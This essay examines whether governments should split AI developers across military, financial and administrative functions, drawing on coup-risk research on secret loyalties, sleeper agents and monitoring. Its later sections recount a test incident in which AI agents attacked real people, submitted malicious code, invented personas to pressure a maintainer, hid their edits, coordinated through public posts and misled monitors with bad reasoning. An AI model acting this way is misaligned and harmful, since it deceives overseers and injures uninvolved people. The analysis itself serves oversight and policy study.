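# Separating AI systems across military, financial and administrative functions

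## What would be separated, and at which level?

A general-purpose AI model is a single model that people can use for many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software or sorting intelligence reports. The best-known examples are Claude, GPT and Gemini. Their developers, the companies that train them and decide how they behave, are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google respectively. Governments and banks now buy such models for work that they used to spread over many specialised programs and a large staff. One developer can therefore serve an army, a treasury and a tax office at the same time. In June 2025, for instance, OpenAI decided to run its existing work for the Air Force Research Laboratory, the US Treasury and the National Institutes of Health as one programme, OpenAI for Government, whose first new partnership was a pilot with the Department of Defense.

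Separation is the proposal that no single model or developer should control several such functions at once. It leaves open what a government would have to keep apart. For example, two agencies can sign separate contracts and keep separate records while both depend on the same model in the same data centre.

### The three functions

The military function covers force and intelligence. Its most prominent AI system in the United States is the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data-analytics company Palantir that combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and helps them choose targets faster. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days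 during Operation Epic Fury, in the war with Iran. Stanley was promoting his own department's system, and the figure does not show how much of the work a general-purpose model did.

The financial function covers public money, payments, banks and markets. According to the US Treasury release *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026), the department's new safeguards verified more than $3.7 trillion in federal payments in one fiscal year. Do Not Pay, the Treasury's service for checking who is entitled to money, works by matching records against lists. This needs no general-purpose model, but it shows how much public money already passes through a single checking service. Banks have gone further in using the new models. Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026), and Anthropic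 says that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 use it. However, "use" could mean handling correspondence, which is very different from granting loans or moving money.

The administrative function covers the state's case-by-case dealings with people over benefits, tax, records, licences and the enforcement of rules. The US tax authority, the IRS, already uses machine-learning models to flag odd tax returns. It is now piloting an AI agent, a program that carries out several steps on its own, which would then read the taxpayer's reply, summarise it, build a case and pass it to an employee for the decision (Bracken, *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, 2026). Such software can make ordinary errors. In July, a congresswoman told officials that some staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs say their claims-processing tools produce incorrect information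 (Robles, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, 2026).

The boundaries between the functions are imprecise. When the IRS resolves a case of suspected refund fraud, it does administrative work, but the result also determines whether the Treasury pays the refund. Any rule that assigned developers by function would have to specify where such cases belong.

### Force, money and records

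A state needs force to back its decisions, money to pay the people who carry them out, and records of who its citizens are and what they owe. Anyone who wants to seize a state needs the same things, and until now has needed many people to supply them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, bases its warning about AI on rulers' dependence on other people. Even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and a workforce to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, and soldiers' reluctance to follow illegal orders has been an important check on power. If AI systems that obey one person replace these people, the check disappears and strikes achieve little.

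Forethought's argument is about AI that may be developed in the future, not Maven or the IRS pilot. This AI would surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and could replace soldiers outright. Force alone may also be enough to seize power, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Money and records probably matter more afterwards, when the new rulers have to pay, tax and identify a population that did not choose them.

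A widely used AI system could turn against the state that uses it because a would-be dictator openly orders it to, or because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack a Department of Education website (DiMolfetta, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, 2026). Conduct like this is a warning sign, but it does not prove that the agents had lasting aims of their own, since an agent may break into a site merely to finish its task.

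A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve a particular person or group. Someone intends the behaviour, but the institution using the model does not know about it. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the most likely person to do this. In April 2025 it judged that training a secret loyalty into a prominent model without being noticed would be very difficult, because the training takes so much technical work. It expects this to become easier once AI systems do that work. A model with a secret loyalty could then help build its successor and pass the loyalty on, long before any army inspects the product it is buying.

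### Two clerks

Separation of duties is the rule that no one party may carry out every step of a sensitive task. Offices that handle money have long used it to guard against people they cannot fully trust. For example, one clerk approves payments but cannot send them, and another sends only the payments a colleague has approved. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology applies the rule to computer systems in its glossary entry *SoD*, which states that no user should hold enough privileges to misuse the system alone. The rule works because a fraudster has to collude with at least one other person, as the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* explains, and it also reduces honest errors.

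Collusion between two clerks is difficult because either one might refuse or tell someone. That protection weakens if copies of one AI model fill both posts. A forged document that deceives one copy will probably deceive the other, and a loyalty trained into the model is present in both.

Separation of duties also differs from separating whole functions. The two clerks perform successive steps of the same task, so each automatically checks the other. An army and a benefits office mostly do not share tasks in this way, so giving them different AI developers would limit how much any one developer holds but would not by itself make either system a check on the other.

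### The levels

A single AI system in a government office consists of layers that several parties supply. From the bottom up, these are the chips and cloud, the model weights, the developer, the integrator's platform, the data, and the official who gives the orders.

Chips and cloud are the hardware a model runs on and the data centres that house it. The US military already keeps some of this infrastructure separate to protect secrets. According to Harper, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that his department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. The department has asked Congress to fund data centres that the government would own and contractors would operate.

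A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. Copies of the same weights are the same model, whatever name or instructions an agency gives them. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov*, from early 2025, describes a workspace where government employees can build custom versions of ChatGPT, all running on GPT-4o, then the company's flagship model.

Systems that share weights always share a developer, but one developer can supply systems with different weights. OpenAI, for example, offers government customers custom models for national security on a limited basis, alongside its standard ones. A soldier and a benefits officer might therefore use models with different weights that were developed under the same managers and with the same training methods.

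An integrator is a company whose platform connects models to an agency's data and tools. Palantir is the integrator for Maven. It owns the platform, although taxpayers funded the development, and the platform's tools include language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies (Toh and Mullins, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). An army can change developers and keep the platform. The Pentagon was attempting roughly this when it prepared to move its classified work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

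Data means the records that a system can read. US law already keeps some of these separate by restricting what agencies may share with each other. Bracken reported that Jim Clifford, the IRS official in charge of the fraud work, would like those limits eased because combined records would make fraud easier to detect. The Treasury has been moving in the same direction and added nine data sources to Do Not Pay within a year, including a limited check against Social Security's records.

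The top level is the official who gives the orders, known in the AI literature as the system's principal (the person or body whose instructions it follows). Using ten models from ten developers is of little help if all ten obey the same president without question.

Two AI systems can be separate at one level but not at another, as an invented example shows. A Ministry of Pensions has a Claims Office, which approves pensions, and a Payments Office, which sends out the money. Each office has its own AI assistant, with its own contract and its own prompt (the standing instructions that set out a model's job).

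| Level | Claims Office | Payments Office | Shared or separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud | A commercial data centre | The same data centre | Shared |
| Model weights | Model A, with a prompt about pension law | Model A, with a prompt about bank transfers | Shared |
| Developer | Company A | Company A | Shared |
| Integrator platform | Company P's case software | The ministry's own payment software | Separate |
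| Data | Claims and medical files | Account numbers and past payments | Separate |
| Official who gives orders | Head of claims | Head of payments | Separate, up to the minister |

This ministry's organisation chart separates the Claims Office from the Payments Office, but the assistants in both run on Model A. Suppose a swindler discovers that Model A accepts a certain kind of forged certificate as genuine. The Claims Office assistant approves the pension and forwards the file. The Payments Office assistant ought to catch the forgery, but because it is the same model, it also accepts the certificate and releases the money. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail together.

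The data centre is a different kind of weakness. If it loses power, both offices stop, so it is a single point of failure. SNIA's *Single Point Of Failure*, a dictionary entry from the data-storage industry, defines the term as one component or path whose failure makes a whole system inoperable. An auditor can usually find a single point of failure on a diagram because everything runs through it. Common-mode failures are harder to spot because the diagram shows two separate boxes but not the weakness they share.

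The ministry could switch the Payments Office to a model from Company B. This would stop the swindler, unless Company B's model has the same blind spot. It would do nothing about the data centre, and a minister who wanted to cut off an opponent's pension could still instruct both offices.

Forethought makes the same point about weapons. It recommends that several manufacturers supply a military's autonomous systems, so that no single manufacturer could subvert enough of them for a coup. But if all the manufacturers use AI from one project, that project could subvert everything they build, so Forethought also recommends that the manufacturers' AI come from several projects.

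### Partition and diversification

After choosing the level, a government can still separate developers in two ways. Partition assigns different functions to different developers, so that none serves more than one. For example, Company A might serve the military, Company B finance and Company C administration. Diversification uses models from several developers within the same function. The Pentagon's general AI portal, for instance, offered Google's Gemini, and in August 2026 the department added ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

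People often confuse separation with diversification, because either one gives a government more suppliers. General recommendations do not clear up the confusion. Forethought, for example, advises governments to buy AI for critical systems "from multiple independent providers", which could mean either. Only its more detailed rule, that developers of military systems should draw on several AI projects, shows that it means diversification, at least for the armed forces.

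The difference between partition and diversification matters once one developer's models can't be trusted. Suppose three developers serve three functions, and Company A's models have a secret loyalty. Under partition, Company A supplies the whole military function and nothing else, which keeps the damage out of the treasury and the tax office but leaves the military with no alternative supplier in place. Under diversification, with the work split evenly, Company A supplies a third of each function. The military then has two other suppliers, but Company A's models are also in the treasury and the tax office.

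Much also depends on how each function uses its several models. On a portal where each employee picks one model, the others are spares. They help if a developer has an outage or withdraws, but they don't check the answer the employee receives. A check requires a second model to examine the first one's work before anyone acts on it, which takes time and computing power. A government that wanted both partition and this kind of check inside all three functions would need at least six developers, two per function, with none serving more than one function.

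## Who proposes separation, and what exactly do they ask for?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed proposal for spreading government AI across developers in Forethought's April 2025 report on coups. They ask for diversification, chiefly in the armed forces. Most other authors ask for the same thing or something weaker. Several of their arguments could support partition, but none of these authors has drafted a rule requiring it.

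### The coup report

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways advanced AI would make a coup easier. AI systems could openly obey one leader, or they could have secret loyalties. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's and use it to plan, hack or design weapons. Exclusive access would be dangerous even if the army had bought no AI, because an executive with automated factories could secretly build a private force.

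These dangers reinforce each other. An executive with obedient AI researchers could have them hide a loyalty in the systems they build, and if rival companies are far behind, there may be no one outside the company with the skill to find it.

Forethought matches most of its rules to the kind of coup they should prevent. It wants military AI to come from several independent projects to counter secret loyalties. It relies on dividing command to stop a president who openly orders the army's AI to seize the capital. To counter hackers, it wants AI's skill at finding security flaws to be used first to repair critical systems. Using several projects probably helps against hackers too. If one project's AI designs most of an army's systems in a hurry, it may reuse the same software throughout, and a few flaws would expose most of the force.

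Forethought suggests that projects of similar capability could deploy AI systems that monitor one another where the stakes are high, which would limit the harm from one project's disloyal models. It mentions this as a benefit of having several projects but does not propose a rule requiring it. It says the method fails once one project has a large lead.

Having several suppliers to choose from does not guarantee that people will use more than one. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, an army has several AI advisers available, but most officers rely on the best one. Coup plotters hack that adviser and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

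Forethought calls its rules preliminary and supports them with scenarios and the history of coups, not tests. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but argues that removing some would require another party's consent, since a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service alone. It also expects many would-be usurpers to be opportunists who would not try to seize power unless they already had the means.

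### Command of autonomous weapons

Forethought's appendix offers two ways to divide command, so that no one general controls every supplier's weapons.

One approach keeps the ordinary chain of command and puts junior officers in charge of small groups of weapons. In an invented force of 1,000 armed drones, for example, 50 officers would control 20 drones each. A general who wanted to use the whole force would have to go through all 50 officers, and any of them could refuse. The other approach lets all 1,000 drones act together, but only after several officials approve the order. Larger changes of objective could need more approvals, and a court could veto unlawful orders.

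The chain of command preserves the check that soldiers have always provided by being able to refuse orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a later list of projects its author would like to see, gives the example of several South Korean commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024. But the officers have to be human, and the groups have to be small because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup. Joint approval suits weapons that must act as one force, though it protects little if the person giving the order can dismiss anyone who withholds approval.

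Both arrangements separate the people who give orders, and an army could adopt either with a single developer. Neither would stop a secret loyalty, because a weapon that secretly serves an outsider ignores the official chain of command when their orders conflict. Forethought therefore also wants several suppliers. It also proposes a remote off-switch under human control, hard-coded so that it does not depend on a neural network behaving as its trainers hoped.

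In its later list, Forethought returns to command and suggests a legal limit on how much autonomous force any one person may control, authorisation by several people, and geofencing, which confines a weapon to a permitted area. In the United States, only a Department of Defense directive governs autonomous weapons, and the government could rescind it at any time. Forethought would therefore like Congress to put such limits into law, perhaps through the defence and intelligence bills it has to pass each year.

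The list doesn't include a rule that governments should buy from several developers, or a partition of AI systems. That doesn't necessarily mean Forethought has changed its mind, since the author was choosing promising projects, not revising the earlier recommendations. The closest proposal is that any future government-controlled AI project should guarantee access in a way that prevents any one company from controlling the whole technology stack.

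### One project or several

A government can buy AI systems from several developers only if several exist. By April 2025 a US congressional commission had called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Such a project could bring the leading American developers into one programme.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments that would carry out most of the largest training runs. It predicts that the partnership would resist foreign spies better than private companies do, have more legitimacy and meet higher safety standards. It concedes that the number of leading projects would fall "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", and it calls for oversight by Congress and the courts.

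Forethought's coup report objects that a single AI project would leave the government and the military dependent on one provider for all their AI. A secret loyalty or security flaw in that provider's models would be present in every system. A secret loyalty would also be hard to find, because nobody outside the project would know as much about hiding one, and the project's own AI auditors might share it. This is close to an argument for separation, since it concerns one developer supplying both the military and the rest of the state. But Forethought's remedy is to keep several projects in existence, not to divide the state's functions among them.

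The coup report acknowledges that centralising could reduce racing between companies, allow more spending on safety and make it harder for foreign adversaries to steal model weights. Davidson and Hadshar had already examined these advantages in Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

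They expect racing to ease somewhat, because Western companies would no longer compete to release models first. The improvement might be modest, since regulation could also slow a race and competition gives companies reasons to expose each other's failings. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling Western computing power might widen the American lead and leave time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might centralise in response, and a large official project might be slow and less inventive.

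It is also unclear whether one project would be more secure than several. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection, but it would be a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. Davidson and Hadshar see no reason in principle why the US government could not protect several projects, though they say they are not experts on this.

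They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no rivals with the expertise to expose misconduct and less reason to sell its best models to anyone else, and it would be closer to the government than any one of several competing companies. Its designers could add checks, for example by limiting its right to lobby or invest in the media. However, these checks would be policies that the project or the government could later drop, whereas a competitor has to offer good products to survive.​

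That argument deserves more weight than their forecasts about China, because it does not depend on guessing how a rival government would react.

They say it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but guess that it is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. They would reconsider if a single project were the only kind that could be made secure, or if misaligned AI were a greater danger than concentrated power. They put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which they say is lower than many others' estimates.

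They also sketch a compromise in which a central project would do only the initial training and safety testing, then share its models with private companies that adapt them and sell access. The sellers would compete, but their models' weights would still have a common origin. An army, a treasury and a tax office could each choose a different company and still depend on versions of the same model, which could share any loyalty that survived the companies' changes.

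Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers another kind of central project, in which several governments develop AGI together. Forethought says it does not currently plan to take most of the series further.

### Earlier statements

The principles behind these proposals are older. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) lists separation of duties among the design principles shared by safety-critical industries. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recommends that AI companies use it to keep any single individual from having undue influence over a system.

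Hendrycks and colleagues also list redundancy, which means having a backup for each safety component, and loose coupling, which means arranging parts so that a fault in one is less likely to spread. Redundancy resembles diversification, and loose coupling resembles partition. But they were advising companies on how to organise themselves, with suggestions such as appointing a chief risk officer, and did not discuss which parts of a government one company should serve. Forethought's coup report also applies separation of duties inside the developer, recommending that different human teams control different stages of building a model, even after AI can do all the work.

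Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, addressed the number of AI developers in the world in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). He proposed a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies, publicly funded but independent of any government. They would build AI to defend against rogue systems, meaning powerful AI that pursues harmful goals. If one laboratory produced a rogue AI, or one country ceased to be a democracy, the others would have AI of comparable strength.

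This is diversification between countries and institutions. It depends on the laboratories sharing their advances so that none falls behind, but sharing methods could spread one laboratory's mistake to the rest. Bengio would also forbid the laboratories from using AI for military or economic dominance. Like partition, this restricts developers by purpose, but he does not assign the army, the treasury and the benefits office to different developers.

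### Other proposals since 2025

Some recent authors want several suppliers for a reason almost opposite to Forethought's. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) warns that a company's policies, updates or withdrawal of service could limit what an army can do. It proposes making models replaceable, so that the state keeps control when a supplier objects or leaves.

An army that can easily replace its AI models is better protected against an unreliable supplier, but a supplier's refusal also has less effect on it. The coup report calls for contracts that give companies as well as governments real bargaining power, including a veto over particularly dangerous uses. An army that can change models overnight has little reason to fear that veto. It is debatable how much is lost by weakening it, since Forethought's later list says that companies are poorly placed to police government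 use, partly because contracts often forbid them to retain any data.

The pseudonymous blogger prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, asks for diversification at more levels than most proposals do. Governments would keep a portfolio of large and small models, compare their answers on critical decisions, and apply the strictest diversity requirements to national security, the courts and essential infrastructure. The post extends the idea to integrators such as Palantir and to chips. It cites as precedent a US military policy from the 1960s to the 1980s that required at least two plants to be able to make critical electronic components.

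In *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, Goodwin and Salem (2026) point out that Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon all build Claude into products that federal agencies use. An agency could therefore buy from three companies and still rely on one developer, so checking for separation requires knowing which model each product uses. Goodwin and Salem do not propose separation as the remedy. They want Congress to bar contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and in the longer term they want civil servants to build the government's own tools. If a single office built all of those tools, the government would again depend on one provider.

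Another proposal is to limit what each model can do. *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI*, a set of rules for a company's government contracts, proposes "scoped" models from which the company has removed particular capabilities. Repurposing such a model should not be worth the effort. This could keep a model built to administer benefits from being turned into a surveillance model, but the same company could supply both. Eric Drexler's older idea of organising AI as many separate services also divides the work without requiring different developers.

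Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) offer the principle closest to partition in *The Digital Gorilla*, which treats AI as a fourth centre of power alongside people, states and businesses. They borrow the American constitution's idea of dividing power so that each holder checks the others. They argue that society should organise areas such as health, finance and security so that "no single actor can become the final arbiter everywhere at once".

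Even this would permit a good deal of concentration, since a developer that ran the AI for the army and the treasury, but not the tax office, would not be the arbiter everywhere. The "actor" may also be AI as a whole, in which case changing developers would make no difference. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest specific measures, including local vetoes over AI projects, competing public and private models, and a ban on AI in decisions such as criminal sentencing and asylum. Such a ban differs from partition because it applies to all developers, rather than limiting which functions any one developer can serve.

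No rule requiring a strict partition has turned up among the proposals of 2025 and 2026, although one may exist in less prominent work. Anyone drafting such a rule would have to address the coup report's advice against a single military supplier, because a strict partition would create one.

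## What could separation contain, and what could it not?

Whether partition is better than using one developer for everything depends on what goes wrong. If a model stops working, the agency needs a backup. If the model works but serves someone else, a backup doesn't help until somebody notices. Until then, the damage depends on how much the model controls and whether anything can overrule it.

### Outages

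One of the best-documented failures of a shared supplier involved security software, not a general-purpose model. CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, the company released an update with a defective file that crashed the Windows machines that received it. Humphreys and Tang, in *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update*, list airlines, banks, retailers and emergency services among those affected. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

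AccuWeather's *We finally know what caused the global tech outage* gives a sector breakdown of Fortune 500 losses, as estimated by the insurance and cloud-monitoring firm Parametrix. Health care lost $1.94 billion, banking $1.15 billion and airlines $860 million. Together these make up nearly three quarters of the firm's upper estimate of $5.4 billion, which excludes secondary losses such as damaged reputations. A supplier's share of all machines is evidently a poor guide to the harm it can do, because a few of its customers may be organisations that everyone else relies on.

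If hospitals, banks and airlines had each used a different security company, the bad file that CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024 would have stopped only one of those sectors. This supports partition, although any of the three companies could then have sent out a bad file of its own. The outage also supports diversification. *The July 19th Global IT Outages*, from the Congressional Research Service, reports that Linux and Mac computers kept running, so an airline with some check-in desks on another operating system could have kept those desks open if its booking software also ran on that system.

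Neither arrangement helps if the models run in the same data centre and it fails. Microsoft's Azure cloud had a separate disruption the day before CrowdStrike's update. In October 2025 a failure at Amazon Web Services, another large cloud provider, disrupted British banks and the UK tax authority's online services on the same day.

CrowdStrike's remedy was to stagger its updates, as Associated Press' *CrowdStrike blames 'undetected error' for outage that grounded thousands of flights* (2024) reported. A government could do this even with a single developer, by giving the tax office a new version of the model a few weeks before the army gets it. This would catch faults that show up quickly, but not a model that behaves well for the first few weeks.

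### Withdrawn models

A developer can also deliberately withdraw its model or restrict what customers may do with it, and unlike an outage, this may be permanent. If one developer serves every function, a dispute about weapons could interrupt benefit payments. The government could also use the developer's civilian contracts to pressure it over the military one. Partition keeps such a dispute inside one function. Diversification provides a spare, but it is useful only if it already has access to the data and staff know how to use it.

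Sometimes the customer has to withdraw a model itself. In July 2026, AI agents attacked real people during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. When AISI found out, it stopped the test and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour. A testing institute can do without its models for a while, but a government that found the same fault in a model running its army, treasury and benefits offices would have to leave the model running in some of them or stop paying pensions. Having a spare therefore matters for misaligned models as well as for broken ones, because the government could switch off the faulty model and keep those services running.

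### Stolen and tampered weights

If a thief copies a model's weights, the government's copy keeps running as before. But the thief can strip the safeguards from the stolen copy and use it against anyone, and no arrangement of government contracts would prevent that.

A swindler could also use the stolen copy for practice, and separation can limit how much this helps. The swindler could try thousands of forged certificates on the copy in private until one passed, then send that one to a real office. If every function ran on the same weights, the practice would help against all of them. Partition would limit the benefit to one function. Under diversification with a second model checking each decision, the forgery would also have to get past a model that the swindler had not been able to practise on. However, three developers have three sets of weights to guard, so a theft from at least one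 of them becomes more likely.

An intruder who alters the model's weights at the developer affects every customer, but tampering with an agency's own copy affects only that agency. The agency can detect a change to its copy by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the developer's. However, the fingerprints will match if the tampering took place before the developer shipped the model.

### Secret loyalties

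Someone inside the developer may tamper with a model to give it a secret loyalty. Researchers have already built what Forethought calls proof-of-concept "sleeper agents", which hide their aims until they can act on them. Such a model would pass ordinary tests in each function. Its copies could act together without communicating, since all of them could wait for the same public event, such as the declaration of an emergency.

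Partition would confine such a model to one function, while diversification would help only if other developers' models examined its work.

A developer's assurances are of limited help here. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of its models, argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which seems to include secret loyalties, is low. But Forethought considers executives at AI companies the most likely culprits, so a government has reason to want the judgement of someone outside the company.

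### An example with numbers

Suppose there are three functions and three developers, and each developer independently has a 5% chance (an invented figure, for illustration) of being compromised over some period. "Compromised" means that somebody hostile controls the developer's model wherever it runs.

With one model everywhere, there is a 5% chance of losing all three functions and a 95% chance of losing none. Under partition, the state loses all three only if all three developers are compromised, and the chance of that is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. The chance of losing at least one function rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%. Partition therefore makes losing all three functions much rarer and smaller losses much more common, but the expected number of lost functions is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 in both cases.

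Now suppose that all three developers' models work in every function and vote on each decision. An attacker must compromise at least two of the three developers, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. Because the same three developers' models vote everywhere, an attacker who succeeds compromises every function at once.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing all three | Chance of losing at least one | Expected number lost |
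|---|---|---|---|
| One model everywhere | 5% | 5% | 0.15 |
| Partition | 0.0125% | 14.3% | 0.15 |
| Three developers voting in every function | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.02 |

Partition makes total loss 58 times less likely than voting does, so a government that feared total loss most would choose partition. One that wanted to avoid any loss at all would choose voting. The 0.7% figure for voting is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that two compromised models would push for the same wrong decision, and they might not if they were controlled by rival parties.

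All these figures depend on the developers being independent. A cause that compromised several at once would raise the chance of total loss back towards 5%.

Voting also works only when the answers can be counted. Three models can vote on whether to pay a pension, but three plans for a military campaign will differ in many details. A person or model then has to compare them, and becomes the target for corruption. A pensions office has time to hold a vote, but a missile-defence battery may not.

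A simpler check is to require two models to agree before anything happens. Both would be compromised 0.25% of the time, which is better than the three-way vote. But there is a 9.75% chance that at least one is compromised, and a single compromised model could block every decision. This may be acceptable for releasing weapons, where wrongly doing nothing is often safer than wrongly acting, but it is much worse for paying pensions.

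Diversification without any voting or checking looks poor on these numbers. If the three developers split the work of each function evenly, there is a 14.3% chance that an attacker holds at least a third of every function. Forethought wants several suppliers of autonomous weapons because it assumes that one supplier's share would be too small for a coup, but coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions. If a third of an army's drones were enough, going from one supplier to three would raise the chance of a successful coup from 5% to 14.3%. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if the rest of the force can and will resist.

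### Unequal functions

The three functions also differ in how quickly they can coerce one another, although the example treats them as equal. Soldiers can occupy a treasury and a tax office within hours and force the staff to work for them. The treasury can stop soldiers' pay and the money for fuel and spare parts, but an army that already has weapons and supplies can hold out for weeks. The administrative offices can refuse to hand over records or to collect taxes for the new rulers, which probably takes longer still to have an effect.

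Automation would weaken resistance through strikes and through withholding pay. AI workers can replace striking officials, and robots don't need wages, though they still need power and parts.

The financial and administrative functions are better able to stop each other, because they share tasks, as the two clerks did. For example, the claims files can show that payments went to people who do not exist.

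If whoever controls the military can take the rest, partition no longer lowers the chance of losing everything. That chance is 5%, the chance that the military's developer is compromised, which is the same as with one model everywhere. Partition also adds a 9.3% chance that the military stays sound while the state loses the treasury, the administration or both. On these assumptions, partition is worse than having a single developer. A vote among models from three developers inside the military would reduce the chance of losing everything to about 0.7%, whatever the treasury used. This supports Forethought's decision to concentrate on diversifying the armed forces.

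This point has two limits. Today's general-purpose models mostly advise and analyse while people hold the weapons, so a compromised model could mislead an army but could not make it march on the capital. Seizures of power also don't always begin with the army. Forethought describes a slower route in which leaders use AI in civilian government for surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents. On that route, separation could help against a disloyal developer by keeping the company that runs surveillance out of the payment systems, but it would not help against a leader whom every system obeys.

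### A misaligned model in practice

A misaligned model may cause harm that nobody planned. The clearest recent example is UK AISI's July 2026 incident. The institute had set seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. UK AISI reported that in ten of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of Mythos 5's 43.

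In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on 28 July because of unusual traffic through Tor, which disguises where internet traffic comes from.

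The people Mythos 5 attacked had no connection with the test. This matters for separation because a contract limits where an agency installs a model but not what the model can reach over the internet. An army's AI agent could break into the treasury's computers even if the treasury had bought its AI from a different supplier. Separation would therefore need network barriers between the functions as well as different suppliers.

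The barriers would also have to stop agents from leaving each other messages. One agent in the test posted public offers to collaborate on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and followed the instructions, although nobody had connected the agents to each other. Using AI systems from several developers might not prevent such contact. TechSpot's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a GitHub account that another AI agent had created.

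Some conditions were unusual. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise by permitted means. Mythos 5 also often described the maintainer as simulated. In October the institute published experiments on how far that belief explained the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, resumed Mythos 5's run from just before it submitted the malicious code, using a simulated internet. They first edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that the attack was harmful and outside its task. With 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of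 25 samples. They note that such an order would normally come in the user's or system's instructions, not in the model's own notes.

Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they had said that attacking would hurt real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, possibly in part because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment. Switching from one developer to the other would not have reliably prevented such attacks.

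For a government, the most important result is probably the gap between how a model answers questions and how it acts. An agency that questions a model before buying it may learn little about what the model will do on a long task. If the army, the treasury and the tax office all accept one model after asking it the same questions, all three make the same mistake. Each would learn more by watching the model work on the kinds of long tasks that agency does.

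Järviniemi and colleagues also found that models justified their attacks with bad arguments. Mythos 5, for example, often took a file written for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Such reasoning can mislead an automated monitor that reads it. Anthropic had concluded that this would probably have caused its monitor to miss Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident. A second developer's model can be a useful check on the first, but it should judge the first model's actions and give little weight to its stated reasons.

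Developers can also be slow to find such behaviour. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real systems during tests. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which the company found in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious. A government that used the same model in several functions could have run it in all of them for seven months before learning of the January case.

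### How much assurance developers can give

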